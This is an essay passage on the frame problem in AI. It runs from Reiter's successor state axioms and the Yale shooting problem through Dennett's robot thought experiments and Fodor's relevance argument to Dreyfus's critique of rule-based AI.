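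The block example has the same problem. Suppose the block starts red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We expect one abnormal change of colour during the painting and one abnormal change of position during the move. But in another minimal model, painting the block also transports it to the garden, so the move changes nothing. This model also has two abnormalities, so the program can't derive that the block was still in the house after the painting. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, notes that McCarthy's own theory of moving and painting blocks turned out to have unintended minimal models too.

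Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes in two other non-monotonic logics, one of them McDermott's own, so the failure didn't depend on circumscription. They traced the failure to time. In the intended model, the abnormality comes as late as possible, but circumscription provides no way to prefer later abnormalities to earlier ones.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham developed a logic with that preference built in. It gives the right answer about Fred, but it wouldn't in every case. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Similarly, if you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, assuming that changes happen as late as possible implies that someone stole it just before you got back, but it could have gone at any time during the day.

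They also had a more general complaint. Non-monotonic logic was attractive because one simple addition to ordinary logic was supposed to produce sensible default conclusions on any subject. But an axiom explains very little if people must first work out which conclusions are sensible and then devise the axiom to produce them. They called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations" on the real theory.

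### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Ray Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a solution that doesn't involve minimising anything. It works in ordinary logic and has one axiom for each fluent, called a successor state axiom, which covers every way the fluent can get its value. Soutchanski derives the axiom for colour in three steps:

1. Write the effect axiom so that it applies to any action *a*. If *a* is paint(*x*, *c*), the colour of *x* afterwards is *c*.
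2. Assume that there is no other way for a colour to change. If *x* was colour *c* and isn't afterwards, then *a* must have been painting *x* some other colour.
3. Combine the two statements:

colour(*x*, result(*a*, *s*)) = *c* if and only if either *a* = paint(*x*, *c*), or colour(*x*, *s*) = *c* and there is no other colour *d* such that *a* = paint(*x*, *d*).

So an object has a given colour after an action if and only if the action was painting it that colour, or it already had that colour and the action wasn't painting it a different one.

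Block A is red in S0. The first action is paint(A, blue), so the block is blue in S1. The next action, move(A, garden), doesn't paint it a different colour, so it is still blue in S2. It can't be green, because it wasn't green before and nobody painted it green. An axiom of the same form for position implies that the block is in the house in S1 and in the garden in S2.

The letter *a* stands for any action, so a single frame axiom covers every action except painting, including moving a block, opening a door and switching on a light.

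The robot with 100 actions and 50 fluents now needs 50 successor state axioms. Reiter also used one axiom per action for its preconditions, such as having some paint, which makes 150 in total. Soutchanski compares this with the worst case of 10,000 frame axioms. His comparison leaves out the axioms stating that different names refer to different actions. The program needs these to distinguish moving from painting, and 100 actions form 4,950 pairs. But writing them requires no knowledge of the world, and a computer could generate them from the list of names. Temperature, the extra fluent that might have required a hundred more frame axioms, now needs only one successor state axiom.

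Reiter's method also deals with Fred. Nothing in the story unloads the gun, so the two axioms are:

- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded already.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action wasn't shooting with a loaded gun.

Waiting isn't on the list of things that can unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded after the wait, and Fred dies. This rules out the unwanted model.

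### The assumption that every cause is listed

The second step of the derivation assumes that the effect axioms cover every way an object can change colour. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption, and Reiter's solution doesn't work without it.

If the assumption is false, the system can prove something false. Suppose someone moves the blue block into a pot of red paint. The colour axiom mentions only painting, so the system will prove that the block is still blue. Adding an axiom about the pot wouldn't help, because it would contradict the existing one. Someone has to replace the colour axiom with one that includes moving into paint as a cause. This logic is also monotonic, so people have to withdraw conclusions by rewriting the axioms.

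The assumption is safe in a microworld, because the designer decides what can happen. Outside a microworld, sunlight can fade the block or a neighbour can repaint it. Schubert thought the ultimate limitation of a closely related method he worked on might be that there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. Logic alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on facts about the world.

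The basic version of Reiter's method, which his paper's title calls "a simple solution (sometimes)", has other limits. It doesn't represent how long actions take, and Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that it leaves out hidden actions by others, simultaneous actions and continuous processes such as pushing an object across a floor.

### Qualifications and ramifications

Two related problems appear when actions take place outside a microworld. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from working. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated it with their telephone call. Someone may have torn the page out of the directory or inked over the number, the listing may be wrong, the caller may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, or the other person may have suddenly fallen ill. You could add a condition to rule out each of these, but you could always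 think of another obstacle.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed stating that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and letting the program conclude that it *probably* will unless it has information to the contrary. They warned that the idea was very tentative and might be useless. In Reiter's blunter method, the designer ignores minor qualifications and treats the listed preconditions as sufficient, so a robot would plan a call as if the line were certain to work.

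The ramification problem is about indirect effects. Suppose a tin is inside a crate in the house, and someone moves the crate to the garden. The successor state axiom for position allows an object's position to change only when someone moves that object. Nobody moved the tin itself, so the axiom implies that it is still in the house.

Adding a general law that things inside a container are wherever the container is would make the system contradict itself, because it could still prove that the tin is in the house and inside a crate in the garden. Minimising abnormalities doesn't settle where the tin is either. The tin may have gone to the garden with the crate, or it may have stayed in the house and no longer be inside the crate. Each possibility needs one abnormality besides the one for the crate.

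A designer can fix this case by rewriting the position axiom so that moving a container also moves its contents. In general, Reiter's basic method requires people to work out the indirect effects beforehand and include them in the axioms. Soutchanski says this can be difficult for arbitrary constraints but is manageable when the dependencies contain no cycles.

Lifschitz describes an alternative that handles indirect effects better, based on the frame default that Reiter proposed in 1980. Under this default, if a fact holds before an action, we conclude that it still holds afterwards as long as that assumption is consistent. The Yale shooting problem made many people doubt this approach, but Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality, not the frame default itself.

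The frame default gives the right answer about Fred if the rule about shooting works in only one direction, so that the program can infer from a loaded gun that Fred dies but cannot infer from his survival that the gun was empty. Nothing then conflicts with the assumption that the gun stays loaded during the wait, so the program concludes that the shot kills Fred.

In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog worked similarly to Reiter's logic, because it treats a statement as false when an attempt to prove it fails. Prolog could therefore serve as a partial implementation of that logic. Suitable versions had existed in 1980, but nobody had thought of using them for this. Later programs called answer set solvers went further. By 2001 one team had used the approach in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts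 of its control system failed. The team could simply state that flipping a switch changes its position, and the program worked out the other effects from rules that described the system.

### What the solution covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", citing Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) and Lifschitz. It says several solutions are now adequate for research in logic-based AI, even though a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Lifschitz makes a narrower claim, about the frame default alone. He considers it "fully exonerated" by 2001, when fast software supported it and it had a serious application in the RCS Advisor.

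This solves the problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed. They needed a way to state what an action changes without writing thousands of rules about what it doesn't change, and logicians found more than one way. So the original frame problem is no longer a good reason to think that a system of explicit rules can't be general.

But the solutions start from a list of fluents, actions and causes that somebody has already drawn up. Reiter's method lets a machine use the information that only paint changes the colour of a block, but it doesn't give the machine a way to find this out or to notice that the list is incomplete. The RCS Advisor could work out indirect effects because people had described the shuttle's control system in detail.

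A short set of axioms also doesn't guarantee quick reasoning. With successor state axioms, a program can answer a question about the present by working backwards. It reduces a question about the block's colour in S2 to one about S1, and then to one about S0, where the colour is given. After a thousand actions, this could take a thousand steps for one fluent, which is manageable, but a billion steps for a million fluents. A program can save effort by checking only the fluents that matter to its task, but the axioms don't specify which ones.

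## Deciding what is relevant

A program with Reiter's axioms can work out whether a block is still blue, but the axioms don't specify when the block's colour is worth checking. In the 1980s several philosophers treated this part of the problem as a puzzle about thinking in general. Wheeler (2008) describes it in *Cognition in Context* as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that suit what is relevant in their context.

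Saying that people simply see what matters doesn't explain how they do it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), compares this to explaining how a magician saws a woman in half by saying that he only makes it look as if he does, which leaves out how he makes it look that way.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room, along with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and it does so before the bomb goes off. R1 has stored in its memory the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it never infers that the bomb will come out too.

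R1's failure is another example of the ramification problem. R1 changes only the beliefs listed in the definition of its action, so it misses the action's indirect effect on the bomb. Dennett thought patching such definitions would only create other problems.

The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1 might eventually have considered the bomb, but any action has an enormous number of implications, and nothing in the design made it consider the bomb before the walls.

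The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off. Even if all the labels are correct, R2D1 has to consider each implication to label it, which takes at least as long as R1D1's method.

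The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had made a similar point about logic. Since ordinary logic is monotonic, adding axioms about relevance doesn't remove any of the unwanted conclusions, but only adds many statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett thought that non-monotonic logics might be part of a solution, but that none of them was a complete solution. He wrote that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen remainder, without going through everything it knows to choose it.

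### What it takes to make a sandwich

Dennett thought that people decide what is relevant all the time. In his example, he decides to make a turkey sandwich and pour himself a beer. The plan is simple, but it depends on a great deal of knowledge. He knows that the bread will stay on the plate when he carries it, that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that he can't spread mayonnaise with his left hand while it is holding the jar, and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He reckons that people know trillions of things like this. A robot that checked a million of them every second would need more than eleven days to get through one trillion.

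He doesn't consciously think about any of this, but it must affect what he does. If he heard that the turkey was poisoned, he would change his plan. If somebody had glued the glass to the shelf, he would be surprised, which shows that he expected to be able to lift it.

Minsky and the computer scientist Roger Schank tried to give machines expectations by storing stereotypes of common situations. A robot with a stereotype of snack-making would assume that everything was normal and watch for a few likely problems. Dennett agreed that this often worked well. But when events departed too far from the stereotype, the programs couldn't recover, and their behaviour looked like that of an insect repeating a fixed routine. A designer then had to add the new case by hand.

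The robots and the sandwich raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The computational question is how a system can update its beliefs or choose an action without examining everything it knows. The epistemological question is how it can tell what is relevant at all. You can answer one without answering the other. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, imagines someone who deals with every task by consulting the top three items on his grocery list. This is fast but useless unless the task involves groceries. R2D1 has the opposite problem, since it can recognise what is relevant but not in time.

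Neither question is the problem of induction, which is about what past experience justifies us in believing about the future. The philosopher James Fetzer thought the frame problem was a special case of it. Dennett replies by supposing that R1D1 has solved induction and assigns the right probability to everything, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Even with the best possible beliefs, R1D1 still has to pick out the one about the bomb.

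### A dispute about the name

Not all of the people who had discovered the frame problem in logic welcomed the philosophers' versions of it. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote Hayes's remark that the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had declared the problem too important to leave to "the hackers", "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1990), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, argues that the problems raised by Dennett, Fodor and John Haugeland only superficially resemble the one in AI, so they are no reason to disparage the usual attempts to solve it. He also thinks that slight variations on familiar AI methods would easily solve the philosophers' problems.

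McCarthy was friendlier in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), where he wrote that it is always pleasant to find philosophers "in a helpful frame of mind" and that understanding the mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms.

Dennett had already apologised for taking over the term "frame problem". He used Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the broader problem of planning in real time, and defended the wider use of the name by arguing that solving the narrow problem might just move the difficulty elsewhere. Something like this did happen with Reiter's solution. Hayes was right that the philosophers had changed the subject, and the solutions in logic still stand. But the philosophers' question of how to decide what is relevant still needs an answer.

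### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

McDermott titled his 1987 reply to the philosophers *We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. Most symbolic programs already used the sleeping dog strategy, which avoids checking everything. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its records of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains, and leaves the other records alone. The work depends on how many records it changes, so it makes the same two updates whether it has a hundred records or a billion.

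This answers the computational question, but R1 blew itself up by doing the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott's defence was that people make mistakes too. A chess novice often overlooks the consequences of a move even though he has all the information he needs to work them out. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a robot that never misses anything, but it doesn't explain why people who miss threats in chess so rarely forget about a bomb on the wagon.

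Chow quotes a different objection from Fodor, who said that the sleeping dog strategy is "empty" unless we have some idea of what counts as a fact. To illustrate this, Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. When he switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. The strategy relies on each action changing only a few facts, but if facts about fridgeons count, switching on the fridge changes an astronomical number of them.

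The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used a similar trick to raise a problem about induction. Suppose we choose some future date and call a thing "grue" if it is green before that date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so it has also been grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, although the first implies that emeralds will be blue after the date and the second that they will be green. We obviously prefer "green", but the reason can't come from the emeralds alone. Goodman's example shows that predictions depend on a prior choice of properties, and Fodor's shows the same about the assumption that most things stay as they are.

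Fridgeons are easy to handle in logic. A program can store one rule that defines them and one fact about whether the fridge is on. It then doesn't need to update anything about individual particles, and can work out whether a particle is a fridgeon if asked.

Sperber and Wilson explain why people don't bother with concepts like "fridgeon". Once you have inferred that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing further follows. But if you infer that some food is in the fridge, it follows that the food will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. Sperber and Wilson admit that some silly concepts, such as those of astrology, support many inferences. Still, they think human thinking mostly relies on roughly true theories, because these give people some control over their surroundings.

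This is a reasonable explanation of why evolution and learning would leave us without the concept of a fridgeon, but it is less helpful to someone building a robot by hand, who has to decide which properties to include. Fodor complained that programmers made this decision case by case, without any principle, and the systems of the time support his complaint.

### Fodor's argument against computation

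Fodor thought that the relevance problem threatened more than robots. He had done as much as anyone to develop the theory that thinking is a form of computation, and he came to believe that it couldn't explain the most interesting kinds of thinking. He developed the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), an essay of 1987 and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Put together, it goes like this:

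1. Central thought, which includes forming beliefs and making plans, is holistic. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other, and how much it matters depends on what else you believe.
2. Computation responds only to local properties of representations, meaning their form.
3. A representation has the same form whatever beliefs surround it, so its form alone can't settle how relevant it is.
4. A computation could therefore be sure of judging relevance correctly only by examining the surrounding beliefs, and in the end all of them.
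5. Nobody has time to examine all their beliefs.
6. People nevertheless judge relevance quickly and fairly well.

Fodor concluded that central thought is not computation of this kind.

In Chow's example of holism, the result of tonight's football match is seemingly unrelated to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, but it becomes relevant if you believe that his favourite team was playing and that he drinks too much whenever it wins. Fodor contrasted this with vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still do after you measure them. Your visual system can't use your belief that they are equal. Fodor called such systems encapsulated, and he thought that computation could explain them because they have so little information to process.

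The premise about form comes from the standard definition of classical computation. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, gives the example of the multiplication method taught at school. It consists of rules for manipulating Arabic numerals, and you can follow them without thinking about the numbers the numerals represent. You would need a different method for Roman numerals, although the numbers would be the same.

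### The same thought in different plans

In his 2000 book, Fodor tries to show that computation would fail here even with unlimited time. For example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow seriously complicates your plans if you were going to sail to Chicago, but not if you were going to drive. The thought has the same form in both cases, so Fodor argues that its form can't determine how much it complicates a plan.

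Ludwig and Schneider (2008) reconstruct the argument in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. Fodor defined a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any plan or theory you add it to. He then claimed that if simplicity were a fixed feature of the belief, the belief would have to complicate every plan or theory by the same amount. Ludwig and Schneider reply that the argument defeats itself, because Fodor's own definitions and assumptions imply that one of its premises is false.

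The claim about a constant amount of complication is hard to accept. A key has the same shape at every door, but whether it opens a door depends on the lock. Similarly, a program can compare the form of "there will be no wind tomorrow" with the forms of the sentences in each plan, and find one about sailing in the first plan but none in the second. It can do this by responding only to form, provided it checks the plan as well as the thought.

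So the argument has to rest on how much the program would need to examine, not on form alone. That changes it from a claim about what explicit rules could ever do to a claim about how much computation they would need.

### The cost of looking

Fodor gives the example of someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. He wrote that the whole of a person's beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search" for this or any other purpose. The philosopher Peter Carruthers agreed that a process with access to all of someone's beliefs would face an "unmanageable combinatorial explosion", but he was more hopeful about avoiding it. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he suggests that sentences of natural language combine the results of several specialised systems, so no single system needs access to all of a person's beliefs.

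Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, reply that a large store of information needn't be slow to search. If the items are in order, a program can rule out half of those remaining at each step, so it can find one item among *n* in about log₂ *n* steps. That is about 30 steps for a billion items, and doubling the store adds only one more. Internet search engines use other indexing methods to find every page that mentions a given set of words, among billions of pages, in a fraction of a second. A process can therefore have access to everything a system knows without examining all of it.

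The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this but says that it misses the harder question. A search engine can quickly find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin", but that doesn't explain how you could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to your task. If you want to know about the beer in your friend's fridge, a search for "beer" and "fridge" may not turn up the football result, even if it is relevant.

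Some relevant conclusions are not stored as beliefs, because they follow only from several beliefs taken together. Forty beliefs can form more than a trillion different groups, and the individual beliefs may not indicate which group is worth considering. Shanahan and Baars reply that people miss most of these conclusions too, so a theory of human thinking doesn't have to explain how anyone could find them all. They agree that it must explain how people ever select the right information from so much.

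### When to stop thinking

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Before R2D1 acts, it needs some reason to believe it has considered enough implications. But it can't be certain that the rest don't matter without considering them too.

Simon's work on bounded rationality suggests a possible solution. People with limited time and computing power can't look for the best option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. Applied to thinking, satisficing means stopping when you have considered enough to get a good result most of the time.

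Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where to draw the line. He also argued that a system with several rules of thumb would need to decide which one to use, then how to decide that, and so on forever. Chow thinks this second objection fails, because a few simple features of a situation could trigger a rule automatically. The rule would sometimes be the wrong one, but there would be no regress. He has more sympathy with the first objection, because saying that people stop when the result is good enough doesn't explain how they set the standard or recognise that they have met it. He is also unimpressed by the best-known research on quick rules of thumb, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues. Most of those rules work best for choosing between two options that you don't know much about, and most everyday decisions are not like that.

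Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory is a more detailed attempt to say where to stop. They treat the relevance of a piece of information as a matter of benefit and cost. The benefit is its effect on your beliefs, and the cost is the effort of processing it. Suppose you have a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, and someone tells you one of these things:

- You have won $500.
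- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Either you have not won $500, or the square root of 2,207 is not 49, but not both.

The message that you have won $500 is more relevant than the list of possible prizes because you learn more from it for the same effort. The message about the square root also implies that you have won $500, since 49 squared is 2,401, but it is less relevant because working that out takes more effort.

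Nobody could calculate the relevance of everything in advance, so Sperber and Wilson propose that people start with whatever is easiest to notice and whatever comes most readily to mind. This can work because attention and memory are not random. Evolution and learning have made people notice sudden noises and moving objects, and seeing a snake reminds them of what they know about snakes. Several lines of thought compete for a person's attention at any time. A line that is producing results gets more effort, and one that has stopped gets less until it dies out. This requires no calculation, only some sensitivity to whether things are getting better or worse. People will sometimes drop a line of thought just before it would have led to something important.

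They don't think a rational person has to do any better. Suppose you decide to cook osso bucco, an Italian veal dish, for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in this dish, but forget that she once said you couldn't find good veal any more. You have missed relevant evidence, but your choice is still reasonable. Fodor's standard was that central thought uses all the relevant evidence available, and they reply that nobody ever meets it. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues similarly for replacing this standard with one that people could meet, at least in principle.

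Fodor may have taken his standard from science, where a result in one field can overturn a theory in another. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that this confuses common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. If Pinker is right, holism is true in the sense that nobody can rule out a belief as irrelevant in advance, but it doesn't follow that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers all their beliefs.

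Relevance theory gives a plausible answer to Hamlet's problem, but the answer depends on memory usually retrieving the right things first. Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that they have no theory of memory of their own.

### Whether people solve the problem

In *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance*, Samuels (2010) argues that the relevance problem is really several problems, and that none of them is a good reason to reject classical computation. Some versions assume that people can do things they almost certainly can't. Others rely on an implausible idea of what classical computation involves. The rest are hard research questions that any theory of the mind would have to answer. In an earlier paper, Samuels replied to Fodor's claim that consulting all your beliefs is the only guaranteed way to judge relevance. He wrote that "guarantees are beside the point",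 because people presumably don't always judge relevance correctly, and may well fail when they would need to consult too many beliefs.

Chow agrees about guarantees but thinks this leaves people's successes unexplained. Computer programs that use rules of thumb successfully don't explain those successes either, because their programmers had already worked out what information was relevant to the task.

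Chow thinks that people don't solve the epistemological problem. It can be very hard to discover what is objectively relevant, which is why science needs teams working for long periods, and even they get things wrong. For all anyone knows, the number of hairs on Caesar's head could have some bearing on next year's economy. In everyday life, people don't try to make sure they have considered everything relevant. They only need useful information to come to mind at the right time, and Chow thinks this depends mainly on how their knowledge is organised.

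He compares it to finding *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase that holds hundreds of books. If the books are ordered by author, you look for Doyle. If they are arranged by genre, you try another shelf when you see *Pride and Prejudice* and look nearby when you see *Murder on the Orient Express*. If they are shelved at random, no method will work nearly as well, unless you are lucky. A quick search finds the right book only because the arrangement of the shelves contains information about where the books are.

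This moves the question to how people's knowledge is organised. Chow suggests that the mind contains something like a network of linked files, in which activating one file can activate others. On his account, the links reflect real connections in the world because people's representations track the world reasonably well. He calls this only a gesture toward a solution, but it makes Fodor's sixth premise much less mysterious. People judge relevance well enough to get by, and a machine would only need to do about as well.

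### Many specialists at once

Shanahan and Baars think Dennett's story has misled people. They call the design of his robot "absurd" because the robot works through a long list of possibilities one at a time. They propose that the brain divides the work among many specialised processes that run simultaneously. These compete for access to a "global workspace", and the brain broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, which can respond with their own. This produces a single train of thought, but each step draws on very many processes.

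Suppose someone looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. In the account that Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor, a central process checks whether the inkblot looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reaches elephants. In their own account, one process is always checking for elephant shapes. The inkblot activates it strongly, and its result enters the workspace without a central process having to consider elephants first. In a computer model, each process could give its own relevance a number, and the program could select the process with the highest.

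They tested the idea against existing models of analogy, which Fodor considered the purest case of holistic thinking because it can connect subjects nobody had thought were related. To find an analogy, a program has to find a useful match for its current problem among everything in its memory. On a machine that does one thing at a time, the number of steps one model, ARCS, takes grows in the worst case as *n*²*m*⁴, where *n* is the number of memories and *m* is the number of statements in the longest description. Ten times as many memories could mean a hundred times as much work. Another model, MAC/FAC, makes a crude comparison with every memory at once and then examines the few best candidates in detail. With enough parallel processors, its running time depends on the length of the descriptions and not on the number of memories.

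In one experiment, words that people saw without being aware of them activated only the brain areas that deal with written words. When people were aware of the words, much more of the brain was active. This fits the idea of a broadcast, but it isn't evidence that the brain selects the right things to broadcast.

The proposal answers the computational question well, but it answers the epistemological one less completely, because each process still needs a way to arrive at the right number. This is fairly easy for a process that detects elephant shapes, since it only has to compare the inkblot with an elephant. A process that stores the football result would have to produce a high number when you wonder about beer, which it can do only if something links the two. The broadcast might provide the link in stages, if beer activates your memory of your friend's drinking and that memory activates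 the football result, but this again depends on how your memories of your friend are connected to the rest of what you know.

Fodor's argument therefore fails because it demands an exhaustive search. He was right that nobody can rule out a belief in advance and that a classical program responds only to form. But people make only fallible judgements of relevance, which don't require examining every belief one by one, and Fodor did not show that a system of explicit rules couldn't make them too. His argument was stronger against the systems that existed, because people had done much of the work of deciding what was relevant. MYCIN's builders decided what its rules could mention, and Cyc's builders divided its assertions into contexts.

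## Dreyfus's argument that skill and context cannot be put into rules

Fodor argued that a classical program would have to examine too many beliefs to judge what was relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a different objection since 1965. He thought people mostly notice what matters without searching through stored facts, and that nobody could turn this ability into rules. If he was right, the builders of MYCIN and Cyc had to decide what was relevant themselves because they could not have written rules for doing so.

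According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), Dreyfus was teaching at MIT when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His approach drew on phenomenology, a tradition that starts from how people experience the world, and especially on the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

### The RAND report

RAND, a research organisation in California, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in the summer of 1964. Newell and Simon objected to his report, which criticised their work, but RAND released it the following year. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had produced many beautifully coloured solutions but no gold.

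In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965, Dreyfus thought that work on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had all run into unexpected difficulties after early success. He attributed these difficulties to a common cause, which he illustrated with a bet on a horse race.

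A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may be upset about a quarrel with the owner, and either could decide the race. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes miss something an intelligent person would consider. Dreyfus then quoted Descartes's passage about reason as a universal instrument.

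He thought people avoid the difficulty by keeping such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness, where they can affect a decision without anyone listing them. He also thought that people, unlike digital computers, could distinguish what is essential from what isn't and tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the occasion requires. These terms name what people do without explaining how they do it, which is the same gap that Dennett's explanation of the magician leaves.

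Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that gamblers overlook allergies and quarrels too. Dreyfus was comparing machines with a person who never misses anything, a mistake Papert called the "superhuman human" fallacy. This is a good reply to the horse-race example, but it doesn't explain how people take account of unexpected facts as often as they do.

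### Four assumptions

Seven years later, Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed the field's optimism to four assumptions:

1. **Biological:** at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain works in discrete steps, with something like a computer's on/off switches.
2. **Psychological:** the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
3. **Epistemological:** people could express all knowledge in formal rules, and a computer could use those rules to reproduce intelligent behaviour.
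4. **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of any situation.

Hubert Dreyfus complained that researchers treated these assumptions as axioms when they were only hypotheses. That is unfair to Newell and Simon, who presented their central idea as a hypothesis. They proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a device that manipulates symbols by formal rules, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quote this themselves in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. The hypothesis contradicts the claim that explicit rules can't produce generality.

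The biological assumption draws support from the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't, like a switch. Dreyfus replied that this doesn't make the brain digital. Each element of a digital computer carries a definite piece of information, but the brain's information may lie in how often a neuron fires, which can vary continuously. Even a digital brain might be a mass of randomly connected neurons that followed no program. AI can do without this assumption, since a machine might be general without working like a brain.

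Dreyfus argued against the psychological assumption on the grounds that a process can fit a rule without following one. Planets, for example, move in orbits that differential equations describe, without solving those equations. Newell and Simon's evidence came from comparing the steps their programs took with what people said while solving the same problems. Dreyfus objected that they had picked tasks on which people can partly report their steps, and had left out recognising patterns and using language. Even on the tasks they picked, the programs' steps sometimes differed from what people said in ways that nobody had explained.

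Someone who accepts all this can still make the epistemological assumption. A cyclist stays upright by riding in a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, but perhaps an engineer could give it to a machine. Dreyfus accepted that rules could describe some abilities, including the ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But he denied that the rules would be enough to reproduce how people use those abilities in particular situations.

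Dreyfus took his main argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If people need a rule for everything they do, they also need rules for applying the rules, and so on without end. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means spicy. To choose between them, it needs a further rule, perhaps that "hot" means spicy if the text has just mentioned a peppery dish. But a text about spicy Mexican food can also use "hot" for temperature, so this rule needs exceptions, and those exceptions need more rules.

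In a computer, the regress of rules ends at inputs that have a direct effect and need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card, so programs can still run. The regress becomes a serious problem only if the world doesn't supply enough inputs of this kind, which is why Dreyfus considered the ontological assumption the deepest of the four.

### What Dreyfus conceded

Turing had answered a similar argument by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Dreyfus agreed that the human body presumably obeys physical laws, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that does. But he said this was irrelevant, because AI researchers were trying to write programs that reasoned about facts in the world, not to calculate the motion of every particle in a brain.

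He also suspected that such a simulation was physically impossible. He cited a calculation by H. J. Bremermann that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. But the limit applies to brains too. A computer with the mass of the Earth would have about 4 × 10²⁴ times as much matter as a brain, so the limit leaves plenty of room to simulate one.

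Given this concession, Dreyfus's argument applies only to programs that work by explicit rules about the world, not to all machines. He often stated his conclusion more broadly, as a limit on digital computers, although he knew that a digital computer could simulate a network of neurons and that such a simulation was a different kind of program. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, argue that systems combining learning with symbolic methods are coming closer to disproving his claims. If such a system succeeded, it would refute his claim about digital computers, but his argument about rules might survive, because the learned part might be what handled context.

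### Facts and situations

Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told anyone who disagreed to multiply by ten, and Cyc eventually had three times that number. Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to count facts at all. To recognise a chair, you have to understand how it relates to other objects and to people. That involves the shape of human bodies, how they get tired, and the custom of having furniture, none of which makes much sense on its own either.

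He made the same complaint about McCarthy, who had defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. One of McCarthy's examples was being at home. Dreyfus pointed out that you can be at home while in the back yard. You can also be inside a house you own and not be at home, because you haven't moved your furniture in yet. Being at home is a human situation, and it doesn't correspond in any simple way to where someone's body is.

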